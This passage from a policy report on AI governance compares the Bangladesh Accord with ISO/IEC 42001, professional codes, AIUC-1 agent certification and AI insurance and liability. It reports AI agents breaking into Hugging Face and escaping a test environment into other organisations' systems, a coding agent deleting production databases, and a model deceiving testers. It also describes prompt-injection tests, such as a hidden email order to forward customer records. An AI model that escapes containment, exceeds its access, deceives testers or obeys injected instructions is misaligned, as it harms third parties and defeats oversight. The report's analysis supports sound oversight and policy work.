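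### Safety, wages and jobs

Deaths in the garment industry fell from about 71 a year to 17 in the Accord's first five years, according to research cited in NYU Stern's *Research on worker safety at factories in Bangladesh* (2019). Accidents with more than five deaths or ten injuries fell from about 17 in 2013 to between two and five a year by 2017, according to The Nation's *6 Years After the Rana Plaza Collapse, Are Garment Workers Any Safer?* The Accord may not explain the whole drop, because neither count separates covered factories from the rest, and Bangladesh also changed its labour law and started its own inspections after the Rana Plaza collapse.

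*The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020) uses national labour surveys from 2003 to 2016 to compare garment workers with a weighted mix of workers in other industries whose pay and conditions had previously moved in parallel. An index of working conditions improved by 0.45 standard deviations after Rana Plaza. Women's wages rose by about 20 per cent relative to the comparison group in 2013, but by 2016 they were at least 20 per cent below it. The estimates cover everything that followed the disaster, including a higher minimum wage, so the Accord may not have caused the fall. But the paper notes that factories paid for most of the repairs themselves while buyers pressed them for lower prices. The unions had made much the same complaint against the two brands in the arbitrations.

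The effect on jobs is disputed. *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* estimates that the reaction to Rana Plaza left Bangladesh with 33.3 per cent fewer garment factories by 2016 and 28.3 per cent fewer garment workers by 2017 than it would otherwise have had. Bossavie and her colleagues found no noticeable fall in employment in the manufacturers' own figures. Both could be right, because employment can hold steady and still be lower than it would have been without the reaction. But the first estimate depends heavily on how fast the industry would otherwise have grown.

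Safety seems to have brought factory owners little commercial reward. *The Impact of Accord & Alliance Compliance Measures on RMG Firm Performance* (Hossain, Iqbal and Chowdhury, 2025) surveyed 322 firms and found that compliance raised labour productivity but had no significant effect on profits or access to markets. In terms of the two-developer game, buyers imposed a penalty, *p*, on unsafe factories but paid safe ones no visible premium, *b*.

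None of these studies shows whether the Accord did better than the Alliance. *Paradigm Shift or Business as Usual?* (Kabeer, Huq and Sulaiman, 2020) surveyed garment workers about both schemes, but its sampling method could not separate their effects. It also cites an estimate that, when unregistered factories are counted, the two schemes together reached only about 27 per cent of factories and 45 per cent of workers.

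### The government objects

The Accord was unpopular with Bangladesh's factory owners, who had no say in it and included some of the country's political elite. The government publicly criticised efforts to increase regulation and union membership in the industry. By December 2018, the Accord's future in Bangladesh depended on a court case, and the court put off its decision until the new year. In January 2019, the government's own inspectorate took over the safety work at 100 Accord factories, according to Sheng Lu Fashion's *Rana Plaza six years on* (2019).

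That May, the Accord's steering committee and the manufacturers' association agreed to create a national body, the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council, according to UNI Global Union's *Brands commit to long-term future and expansion of International Accord*. The council took over the inspections in 2020. Manufacturers, brands and unions each have six of the 18 seats on its board, so factory owners now help govern the body that inspects their factories.

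FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord extended by three months* reported in 2021 that unions and campaign groups had warned that the council would not hold individual brands to the legal obligations they had under the Accord. The solution was to give inspections to the council and keep the brands' obligations legally binding through a separate contract between brands and unions, the International Accord, which has been in force since September 2021. The government had been able to threaten the foreign inspectors' right to work in Bangladesh, but it had much less power over a contract between European retailers and union federations based in Switzerland.

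By 30 September 2026, the Bangladesh programme covered 248 brands, 1,766 factories and 2.8 million workers. The overall repair rate was 81 per cent, but serious gaps remained. At the end of June, inspectors had verified repairs for only 55 per cent of problems with fire alarms and 52 per cent of those with sprinklers and other suppression systems, according to the RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). The figure for boilers was 13 per cent, although factories said they had fixed 73 per cent of the problems. Regular follow-up inspections of boilers had begun only in June 2025.

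The brands and unions extended the model to Pakistan in January 2023, more than a decade after a fire at a Karachi textile factory killed over 250 people. By March 2026, inspectors had visited 351 factories there, according to IndustriALL's *Thirteen years on*. Hugo Boss and the Polish company LPP declined to sign when the Pakistan agreement came up for renewal, IndustriALL reported. The main agreement's current term ends on 31 December 2026, and the agreement provides for an automatic three-year renewal. However, International Accord's *13 Years after Rana Plaza* (2026) said the parties were preparing to negotiate, and IndustriALL's general secretary worried that brands might try to "water it down".

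### What AI could borrow

The Accord's inspectors checked factories against a building code, looking for hazards such as locked gates, overloaded floors and missing alarms. Frontier models have no equivalent code, and a model may have a dangerous ability that no test has revealed. Inspectors could look for the more visible hazards around a model, such as a test network with an open route to the internet, in much the same way.

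Repairs are a bigger difficulty. Builders know how to fit a fire door, so it was reasonable to give a factory a deadline. A developer that finds its model deceiving testers may not know how to stop it, and a deadline won't help. An AI contract could instead require the developer to withhold the model until independent testers were satisfied, but this would cost the developer far more than a fire door costs a factory.

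AI developers also have more bargaining power than their customers, whereas in Bangladesh the brands had more than the factories. More than 5,000 Bangladeshi factories competed for orders from a few hundred brands, and losing those orders could close a factory. A handful of frontier developers sell to a huge number of customers, few of which could do them much damage by leaving. Governments and very large companies can put safety conditions in their contracts, but they would probably have to act together, as the brands did.

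Arbitration doesn't depend on any of this. Developers in different countries could sign a contract with an arbitration clause like the Accord's, and courts in most major economies would enforce an award. The duties would have to be specific enough for an arbitrator to judge, such as publishing test results before release. A promise to "make the model safe" would be even harder to arbitrate than the brands' promise to make repairs affordable.

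Published reports and a protected chief inspector would also work for AI, provided the inspector could withhold details that would help an attacker. At Dress and Dismatic, having an inspection report let workers challenge their managers, though INPO's argument that secrecy encourages frankness still has some force. AI researchers could use such reports at least as well, and they are much harder to replace than garment workers. But they could enforce a right to refuse unsafe work through arbitration only if they had an organisation, like the garment workers' IndustriALL and UNI, that could sign the contract and find lawyers to bring a case.

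## ISO/IEC 42001: AI standards from international and professional bodies

Unions had as many seats as companies on the Accord's governing committee, but only countries have votes on the committee that writes international AI standards. The European Trade Union Confederation and Consumers International can comment on drafts and send experts, but they cannot vote. The committee's best-known standard is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), usually called ISO/IEC 42001. It sets out how an organisation should manage its work on AI, and an independent certifier can check whether the organisation complies. A certificate is good evidence that a management process exists, but it is not evidence that a model is safe.

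### How an international standard is made

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work together on information technology, and in 2017 they set up a joint subcommittee on AI called SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, one per country, and the American one runs its secretariat. According to ISO, SC 42 had 31 participating members and 16 observers in December 2020. A 2025 study by Roberts and Ziosi, *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, puts the figures at 45 and 25.

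The joint directives of ISO/IEC (2026) lay down the procedure:

| Stage | What happens | Time | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks | Two-thirds in favour, and at least five members offering experts |
| Preparatory | A working group of experts writes a draft | Not fixed | Consensus among the experts |
| Committee | Countries comment and the group revises | 8 to 16 weeks a round | The chair's judgement that there is consensus |
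| Enquiry | All national bodies may vote on the draft | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | All national bodies may vote on the final text | 6 weeks | The same two thresholds |
| Publication | Staff correct errors and publish | Up to 6 weeks | |

Consensus here means that no important interested group sustains opposition on a substantial issue. It doesn't require unanimity. A country that still objects at the committee stage can appeal but has no veto.

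The votes and comment periods add up to 38 weeks by default, not counting the time spent drafting and answering comments. Committees can sometimes save time by skipping the committee stage, or by publishing straight after an enquiry vote that leads to no technical changes. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that hasn't reached the approval stage within 36 months, although they can grant one extension of up to a year.

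The rule about negative votes is often harder to satisfy. If SC 42's 45 participating members all voted and nobody else did, 30 votes in favour would meet the two-thirds threshold. But the 15 votes against would be a third of the total, so the draft would fail. It would need 34 votes in favour, so any 12 members could block it. Abstentions don't count, and nor do negative votes without technical reasons.

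Large companies can lose these votes. In 2007, a draft standard for Microsoft's Office file format failed a fast-track vote in SC 42's parent committee. After a meeting about the objections, countries had 30 days to change their votes. Quality Digest reported that the draft then passed, with 75 per cent of participating members in favour and 14 per cent of all votes against.

### Who pays for the experts

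ISO and IEC don't pay the experts who write the drafts. Their employers usually cover their salaries and travel, while dues from national bodies fund most of the Geneva offices' costs. The experts formally serve in a personal capacity, but organizations that can afford to send experts have more influence. One interviewee told Roberts and Ziosi that Big Tech's well-paid specialists work 80 hours a week, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable with the process.

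Some large companies also place staff on several countries' national committees. This partly defeats the one-country, one-vote rule, since a single company can help shape several countries' positions.

Other AI companies hardly take part. Interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent and suggested that companies like it have little reason to learn the procedures. A phone maker has to follow shared technical standards for its phones to connect, but an AI model works without a safety standard.

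### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The full text of ISO/IEC 42001 is available in the Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). An organisation that wants to comply must first decide which of its activities the management system will cover. Its top managers then adopt an AI policy and decide who is responsible for carrying it out.

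The organisation must also set risk criteria, which separate the risks it will accept from those it won't. Staff assess the likelihood and consequences of each risk, including those for society, and compare the results with the criteria. They must also assess how an AI system could affect people when it is used as intended and when it is misused in foreseeable ways.

Next, the organisation chooses its controls, the measures it will take to manage the risks. An annex lists 38 of them, such as keeping event logs and recording where training data came from. The organisation can leave out any of these if it explains why in writing. A manager must approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains. The organisation must then audit itself at planned intervals, report the results to management, and find and correct the causes of any failures.

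Suppose two developers each discover that their new model can break into a well-defended company network. The first decided beforehand that this would be unacceptable, so it withholds the model. The second set looser criteria, so it adds monitoring, has a manager sign off on the remaining risk, and releases the model. Both could be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, because the standard sets no limit on a model's hacking ability. An auditor could still object if the second developer had ignored the likely victims or broken its own policy.

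ISO/IEC describe 42001 as a way of managing risk across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". At a 2026 conference, OECD economist Luis Aranda criticised AI standards more broadly, saying that they describe what good looks like but "don't tell you how to measure good" (White, *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*).

ISO/IEC 42001 could have covered the internal test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face only if OpenAI had included its research in the scope of its management system. OpenAI would then have had to assess the risk beforehand and look for similar weaknesses afterwards, but it would still have decided for itself how tightly to seal the test network.

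Management standards can still be useful, since bad management causes accidents. One of ISO/IEC 42001's 38 controls is a process for staff to report concerns, and the accompanying guidance recommends anonymity and protection from reprisals. Such a process could have helped the contractors at Peach Bottom. But Li, Khanna and Vidovic found that requiring American chemical makers to get their management systems certified had no significant effect on accidents.

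### How the standard crosses borders

National standards bodies have the right to republish an ISO or IEC standard as their own. India adopted 42001 in July 2024 without changing its substance. Slovenia published the European version in May 2026, as SIST's *Information technology* (2026) records. Adoption doesn't make the standard compulsory, but it gives officials a national document to cite in a tender or a regulation. The European standards bodies, however, are writing some of their own standards for the EU's AI Act because existing international ones were inadequate for it.

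A certificate issued in one country can be recognized in another through agreements between accreditation bodies. Suppose a Japanese certifier approves a developer in Tokyo, and a hospital in London wants to know whether it can rely on the certificate. The UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) has never examined that certifier, but a Japanese accreditation body has. Accreditation bodies in many countries have signed mutual recognition arrangements, under which they review one another's work and treat one another's accreditations as equivalent to their own. The International Accreditation Forum, an association of accreditation bodies, built the main arrangement for management systems.

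Mutual recognition can spare the developer a new audit in every country by making a certificate issued in Tokyo equally credible in London. It doesn't make the certificate prove anything more, so the hospital can still ask for further evidence, and probably should if it wants to know about the model itself.

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules give international standards some legal weight. Under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that regulates a product must base the regulation on relevant international standards, unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate aim. The WTO's appeal judges applied this rule in 2002, when they ruled against the European Union for reserving the name "sardines" for a single species even though an international food standard let Peru sell a related fish as a kind of sardine.

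The rule is much weaker for AI. Roberts and Ziosi call its exceptions broad and note that countries' standards diverge in practice. The agreement covers goods, but many customers use frontier models over the internet, which looks more like a service. A government that doesn't regulate AI has no duty under the rule, and even one that followed 42001 faithfully would still have to decide how much risk to allow.

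### Engineers' societies and their codes

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional society that writes standards. In many of its projects, individual engineers vote instead of countries. Its 7000 series covers ethics in technology design. IEEE 7000 describes how a design team can identify the values of people affected by a product and turn them into technical requirements. IEEE 7001 defines levels of transparency for autonomous systems, based on how transparent a system is to groups such as its users and accident investigators. These levels are closer to a measurement than anything in 42001. IEEE 7003, from 2024, describes ways to address bias in algorithms. The IEEE is also working on criteria for evaluating large language models.

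Professional societies also have codes of ethics for their members. The IEEE's code puts public safety first and tells members to disclose dangers promptly. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computer scientists, revised its code in 2018 to call for "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning. It also says members may need to blow the whistle if their managers won't act on a danger.

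Either society can expel a member who breaks its code. BCS, the British professional body for computing, can also take away a member's chartered status. These penalties are mild in AI because an AI researcher expelled from the ACM can keep working, whereas a doctor who loses her licence can't practise. The codes apply to individuals, so none of these societies can discipline the companies that develop AI. In practice, the codes may be most useful to an employee who objects to a project and wants to show that her profession agrees with her.

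The UK government's technology department, DSIT, promised in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) to support a consortium that would build a stronger profession of people who check AI systems. The consortium launched in June 2026, led by BCS. The trade body techUK runs its industry advisory group, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). The founding members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution (BSI), the national measurement laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, none of which is an AI developer.

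The consortium has an initial term of one year. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what the consortium should produce in that time, including a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering practitioners. The most useful item may be its work on what information different kinds of check require, because even a skilled and honest assessor can't find much if the developer withholds the model's test results.

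Removal from a register would hurt an assessor only if clients insisted on hiring registered assessors, and so far no client is required to. But BCS wants to go further, and in September 2026 its deputy president, Emma Logan, called on the whole AI industry to professionalise (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*).

The government also has an economic motive. It estimates that AI assurance was worth about £1 billion to the British economy in 2024 and could be worth £18.8 billion by 2035. That forecast may be optimistic. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* includes both the forecast and a techUK director's estimate that the market could grow sixfold in a decade, which would make it about £6 billion.

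### Whether formal bodies can standardise the frontier

Roberts and Ziosi argue that bodies like ISO should leave the newest problems to others. They looked in detail at one problem, fairness in large language models. An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to produce, and by then developers may have replaced the models it was written for.

The subject is also unsettled. A program that sorts job applicants is fairly easy to check for bias, because an auditor can count whom it selects. Under the American "four-fifths rule", if the program picks 50 per cent of the men, it should pick at least 40 per cent of the women. A language model writes about many subjects, so there is no single rate to measure. Even the four-fifths rule can't be used everywhere, according to one interviewee, who said that a standard following it would be illegal to deploy in Britain.

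They propose dividing the work. Formal bodies would handle "trailing-edge" issues, which experts already understand fairly well, such as how a company should organise its risk management. Faster partners, which could be government AI safety institutes or groups like MLCommons, would write the detailed tests. MLCommons is an engineering consortium that publishes safety benchmarks and already has a formal link with SC 42. The safety institutes' links with the standards bodies seemed weak.

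Roberts and Ziosi consider two alternatives. The first is to let newer organisations take over completely, as the Internet Engineering Task Force did when ISO tried to write standards for the internet. But internet companies needed common protocols for their products to work, while AI companies have much less reason to agree on demanding safety rules without outside pressure. The second is for ISO to use its fast-track procedures more often. These would still be slow compared with AI development, and their lighter scrutiny would make it easier for companies to capture the process.

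*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a paper from an Oxford-led group, supports the idea of a partnership. It compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards, mostly leaving out 42001 because it covers much more than risk. The companies' frameworks name specific dangers, and some use early warning signs to trigger deeper testing or provide for outsiders to stress-test a model. The general standards rarely include any of this.

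But the standards, unlike the frameworks, require an organisation to define risk, justify its limits, and connect its test results to the likelihood and severity of harm. In aviation, for instance, the accepted limit for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. AI developers mostly describe a disaster in words and give no probability. It is also often unclear whether a given danger level means as much risk in hacking as in biology.

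Aviation's precision would be hard to copy because aviation regulators have decades of flight records, and nobody has similar data for frontier models. Developers don't need such data to meet the more basic requirement of explaining why they set a threshold where they did. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards include this requirement.

### The case for consensus

Defenders of the formal process say its slowness makes the resulting standards more credible. UKAS argues that public trust in AI depends on credible checks, and that their credibility comes from standards that many different interests have agreed on. A few developers may write a technically excellent test in a month, but their competitors and the public have some reason to wonder what they left out.

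Slowness also matters less for a standard like 42001. It requires an organisation to assess its risks without specifying a test, so a new generation of models doesn't make it obsolete. But without a specified test, compliance shows very little about any of those models.

Few insiders think the process can stay as it is. "AI is testing the system like nothing else ever has," David Bell, BSI's director of standards policy, said at the conference White covered. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, says that formal standards need to be developed much faster. But some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that efforts to include more people had slowed the work further, because newcomers reopened questions that the others had nearly settled.

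The division of labour looks sensible, although formal bodies could probably take on more than it suggests. Engineers have long known how to isolate a test network, keep reliable logs and protect staff who report problems. Standards bodies could write firm requirements on these for frontier developers without waiting for researchers to agree on how to test a model for deception. The tests themselves are a harder problem. The ITU report points out that developers mostly check for dangerous abilities that they hope not to find, which is different from verifying that a model is safe. If the fast partners are mainly the developers' own associations, the companies will be setting the tests for their own models.

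### China and poorer countries

Each country has one vote in SC 42, so China has the same formal weight as the United States, which no association of American developers would offer. China has shown an interest in this kind of forum. SC 42 held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018, and according to the ITU report, a Chinese vice minister, Shan Zhongde, called for an open and inclusive approach to international standards for open source. A formal body is one of the few places where both countries already vote on the text of standards, so it could produce a written rule that American and Chinese developers both follow.

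Poorer countries have the same vote as rich ones but use it less. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that rich countries sent far larger delegations and that members from the Global South often abstained. Because abstentions don't count, they give the countries that do vote more power. If all 45 of SC 42's participating members voted and no one else did, a draft would need 34 votes to pass and 12 countries could block it. If 15 of them abstained, 23 votes could pass it and eight countries could block it. The countries that abstained might still adopt the result as their national standard. Roberts and Ziosi recommend small, continuing grants to help academics and people from poorer countries take part, but they found few examples of such funding.

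## Buyers and insurers: certification that customers ask for

No law requires an AI company to get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but a customer can refuse to buy without one. An insurer can charge more to cover an AI product that fails its tests, or decline to cover it. Since 2025, these two pressures have created a small market in certificates for AI products sold to businesses. The certificates deal mainly with failures that cost the customer money, and much less with disasters, which would mostly harm people who never bought the product.

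### How a buyer can enforce a standard

A certificate helps a buyer only if careless companies find it harder to get than careful ones do. Suppose it brings a vendor $200,000 a year in extra sales. A vendor with good security spends $80,000 to pass the audit, while a careless one would have to spend $300,000, mostly on fixing its product. Only the careful vendor applies, so the buyer can rely on the certificate without understanding the product.

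If a lenient auditor lets the sloppy vendor through for $120,000, both vendors apply and the buyer can't use the certificate to tell them apart. But if the audit stays strict and the extra sales rise above $300,000, the sloppy vendor fixes its product and applies too. A strict certificate can therefore let buyers identify careful vendors and, if enough money depends on it, lead the others to be more careful.

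A large buyer can make the certificate a condition of its contracts. If a bank in Frankfurt requires one from every supplier of AI software, a supplier in Bangalore has to get certified or lose the bank's business, even if no German regulator has power in India.

Buyers seem to be asking companies about AI governance, though this is weaker than a contractual requirement. When KPMG Canada (2026) announced its own ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in August, it said business leaders, boards and regulators increasingly want to know how companies govern AI. The firm also advises clients who face those questions, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise them.

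### Who holds ISO/IEC 42001

Voluntary management standards can spread widely. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists nearly 1.5 million certificates for ISO 9001, which covers quality management, and about 97,000 for ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security. ISO/IEC 42001, then a year old, isn't among the survey's 16 standards, so evidence of its uptake comes mostly from individual companies' announcements.

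Among AI developers, Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025 and IBM later obtained one for its Granite models, according to AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*. Other holders include the automation company UiPath, Singapore's Changi Airport and KPMG's American firm, which was certified in November 2025. BDO's *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust* notes that certification is less common among organisations that use AI only internally. This is what one would expect if companies get certified mainly to reassure customers.

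An ISO 42001 certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. Anthropic's was probably still valid in July 2026, when the company disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, as CFO Dive reported. A customer who took the certificate as a promise about the models would have misread it, though the certifier didn't necessarily make a mistake.

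### AIUC-1: testing the agent itself

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, such as answering a company's phones or changing its code. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in July 2025 along with plans to sell insurance. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk", as Goldman (2025) reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*

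The standard has 51 requirements, according to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a sales listing for a support service. They cover security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and harm to society. A vendor seeking a certificate first chooses which of its agents to submit. AIUC's staff then look for gaps and help the vendor close them. An outside auditor reviews the agent's production code, settings and logs, while AIUC tries to make the agent misbehave.

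The tests include prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. For example, a customer might email a support agent a hidden order to forward other customers' records. The agent passes if it ignores the order. Schellman, the first firm AIUC accepted as an auditor, says certification involves thousands of such hostile scenarios, drawn from real incidents.

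The whole assessment usually takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. The audit recurs every year, and AIUC repeats its technical tests at least every quarter. According to Sensiba, another auditor, AIUC also updates the standard itself every quarter. An ISO committee would take longer than that to vote on whether to start a revision.

KPMG put aIQ Capture, a voice agent that interviews the firm's staff and summarises what they know, through more than 900 tests. KPMG's Aisha Tahirkheli told CFO Dive that the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities, but that a certificate doesn't eliminate risk and not every agent needs one. Cursor and Lovable, which make AI coding tools, also have certificates. So do Fieldguide, which makes software for auditors (Fieldguide, 2026), and BlackLine, a financial software company (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1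 Certification*).

Accountants may do more than anyone else to spread AIUC-1. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that the AICPA, the American professional body for accountants, announced a joint certification with AIUC in October 2026. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) explains that the certification combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an accountant's report on how a service company protects its systems and data. Software buyers already use SOC 2 to screen vendors, so they could add AIUC-1 without creating a new procedure.

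### Who checks the certifier

The strongest objection to AIUC-1 is that the company behind it, AIUC, writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. The security executive Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were often too generous. AIUC also has personal ties to Anthropic, a frontier developer. Kvist was Anthropic's first product hire, and Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, is an investor in AIUC.

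AIUC's founders reply that insurance makes them careful, since they would lose money if the agents they certified kept failing. This is a better answer than the rating agencies had, but how strong it is depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Established insurers back its first policy. If they pay most of the claims, AIUC has less incentive to be careful, although those insurers then have good reason to watch its testing.

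The vendor also has some control over how hard the examination is, because it chooses its auditor and auditors want repeat business. SOC reports have the same arrangement, and accountants have warned in the Journal of Accountancy that promises of "fast and easy" reports threaten the scheme's credibility. AIUC-1 also doesn't define "AI agent", so a vendor can submit its simplest product and advertise the certificate on its website. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, model version and data the audit covered.

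The certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 are more independent. For instance, American, Dutch and British accreditation bodies, none of which sells insurance, have approved BSI to certify against it. But its auditors examine a company's management system, not its product. Zeltser sensibly recommends that buyers ask for both this independent check of how a company is run and a less independent test of what it sells.

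### Insurers pull back, and a few move in

*When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) reports that a coding agent deleted production databases at a company called PocketOS in April 2026. Existing insurance is poorly suited to accidents like this because most cyber policies are written for security events, such as a hacker breaking in, while an agent can do the damage with access the company deliberately gave it.

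Until recently, many business insurance policies neither explicitly included nor excluded AI, and a policyholder could hope they would pay. Insurers call this "silent" cover and have begun to end it.

| Who | What they have done | Losses affected |
|---|---|---|
| Verisk, which writes standard policy wording | Issued three optional exclusions for generative AI, effective January 2026 | Injury, property damage and advertising injury under general liability policies |
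| W. R. Berkley | Introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion in 2025 | Claims against directors, professionals and trustees |
| QBE | Kept AI within its cyber policies | Conventional cyber incidents that AI causes |
| Munich Re, AXA XL and Armilla | Sold cover specifically for AI | Poor model performance, false outputs and infringement of intellectual property |
| AIUC and established insurers | Insured ElevenLabs' voice agents in February 2026 | Financial loss from false outputs, and data leaks |

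Verisk's definition of generative AI covers any trained system that can create text, images, audio, video or code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That includes every chatbot and coding agent on the market. AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American have asked regulators for permission to limit AI claims, S&P Global reported.

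It isn't clear how many policies now exclude AI. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, expected exclusions to spread quickly to most types of cover, but said that some insurers might prefer to charge extra for the risk, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's exclusions, argued that without them insurers might refuse to cover some businesses at all. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reported that cyber insurers have mostly clarified their wording instead of excluding AI.

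Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the US government to help build an AI insurance market so that businesses can adopt AI faster. Some delay may be useful for safety, because a hospital that can't insure an AI agent might wait or ask the vendor for better evidence. But it might also go ahead uninsured. Many businesses have used agents without knowing whether their policies covered them, so the commentator Neely's claim in *AIUC $40m* (2026) that "an uninsurable agent is an undeployable one" seems too strong.

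### What a premium can reward

Kvist wants AI agents that pass AIUC-1 to cost less to insure, just as cars with airbags may. Reinsurance News reported that AIUC ties the price and availability of its cover to audit results. To qualify, ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, had to put its agents through more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to *ElevenLabs introduces AI agent insurance for enterprise voice AI deployment*.

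Suppose an untested agent has a 3 per cent chance each year of causing a $5 million claim, and better safeguards would cut this to 1 per cent. The insurer's expected annual payout would fall from $150,000 to $50,000. If the insurer passes the saving on to the vendor, the vendor has a reason to spend up to $100,000 a year on the safeguards. In the two-developer game, this saving works like the buyers' premium, *b*, except that it comes from an insurer that has paid to find out whether the vendor deserves it.

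But the insurer has to tell a 3 per cent risk from a 1 per cent risk. If it covers 100 agents of the riskier kind for a year, it should expect three claims, but about one time in five it will see one or none. To be confident, it would need many more customers or several years of records, and by then the vendors will have replaced the models. Claims Journal reported that insurers have little history of AI claims and find the risk hard to price.

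AIUC's tests are a way around this problem, because they measure an agent's behaviour before it causes any claims. But until an insurer has enough claims to learn whether agents that pass do less damage, a discount for certified agents is partly a guess.

The market is also much smaller than its founders hoped. Kvist predicted in 2025 that insurance for AI agents would be worth $500 billion by 2030. Munich Re expects the whole cyber insurance market to reach about $28 billion by then, so Kvist's figure is nearly 18 times as large.

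### Whether certified companies are safer

Even if certified agents cause fewer claims, certification may not be the reason. Careful vendors are more likely to apply, and their agents might have been safer anyway. Insurers and buyers can still use the certificate to choose safer agents. But a scheme that only identifies careful vendors protects everyone else only to the extent that careless vendors lose customers.

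Voluntary programs can also attract worse performers. Firms that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than average, and Li, Khanna and Vidovic found that its later switch to compulsory certification had no significant effect on accidents.

AIUC-1 might do better than Responsible Care because its testers attack the product, whereas Responsible Care's certifiers reviewed management systems. To find out, researchers could compare the change in agents' incident rates after certification with the change for similar agents whose vendors never applied. Both certified and uncertified vendors would need to report incidents, much as American chemical plants had to report their emissions.

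### Harm that no customer pays for

Businesses worry about the risks AI could create for them. Kvist told Fortune that when Nat Friedman ran GitHub, customers hesitated to adopt its AI coding assistant, Copilot, because of the intellectual property risks. Friedman later led AIUC's first investment round. GitHub's customers were protecting themselves, and buyers have little reason to pay extra to protect third parties.

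To meet AIUC-1's section on society, vendors must "implement or document" guardrails against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of these controls. That may be reasonable for an agent that books appointments, but it is a weak test of the frontier model the agent runs on.

Some of the most worrying models have no customers to ask for certification. One example is the internal research model that OpenAI mainly blamed for the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face also had no contract through which to demand safer testing.

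Another problem with insurance is that AI policies pay between $9 million and $50 million, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, while the possible losses run into billions. If a developer's model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected harm is $100 million a year. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million expects to pay only $50,000 a year for such disasters, and sets its premium accordingly.

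Suppose the developer could halve the risk by spending $5 million a year. The public would be better off by $50 million a year, but the developer's premium would fall by about $25,000. A developer that looked only at its premium would not spend the money.

Insurers can't easily fix this by selling bigger policies. They can afford to insure houses because few burn down on the same day, but one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. An executive at Verisk told Claims Journal that some in the industry are already discussing exclusions for such events. Insurers are therefore most likely to exclude the worst risks.

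### Bringing the harm into the price

Liability law could give a developer a reason to prevent harm to people who aren't its customers. If victims can sue, the developer has to count the damage as a cost even if its customers don't care about it. In the example, suppose the developer could pay $20 billion before going bankrupt. Its expected liability would be $20 million a year, so halving the risk would save it $10 million, and the $5 million safeguard would be worth buying.

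A $30 million safeguard would still not be worth buying for the developer, although the public would gain $50 million from it. Bankruptcy caps the developer's losses, and the victims bear the other $80 billion of damage. Courts could in principle reduce the gap by awarding extra damages for smaller accidents that might easily have become disasters, so that the developer pays for some of the risk while it still has the money.

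In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) argues for three legal changes that would make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. As the title suggests, he thinks courts can't do enough under existing law.

Private standards could help courts decide whether an AI developer took enough care. Companies have long owed a duty of care to anticipate and reduce the harm their products may do. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) points out that courts judge doctors partly by the standards of their own profession. A developer that skipped a test its competitors all ran would find it harder to argue that it had been careful. But a careless developer certified under a weak standard could use its certificate to defend itself in court.

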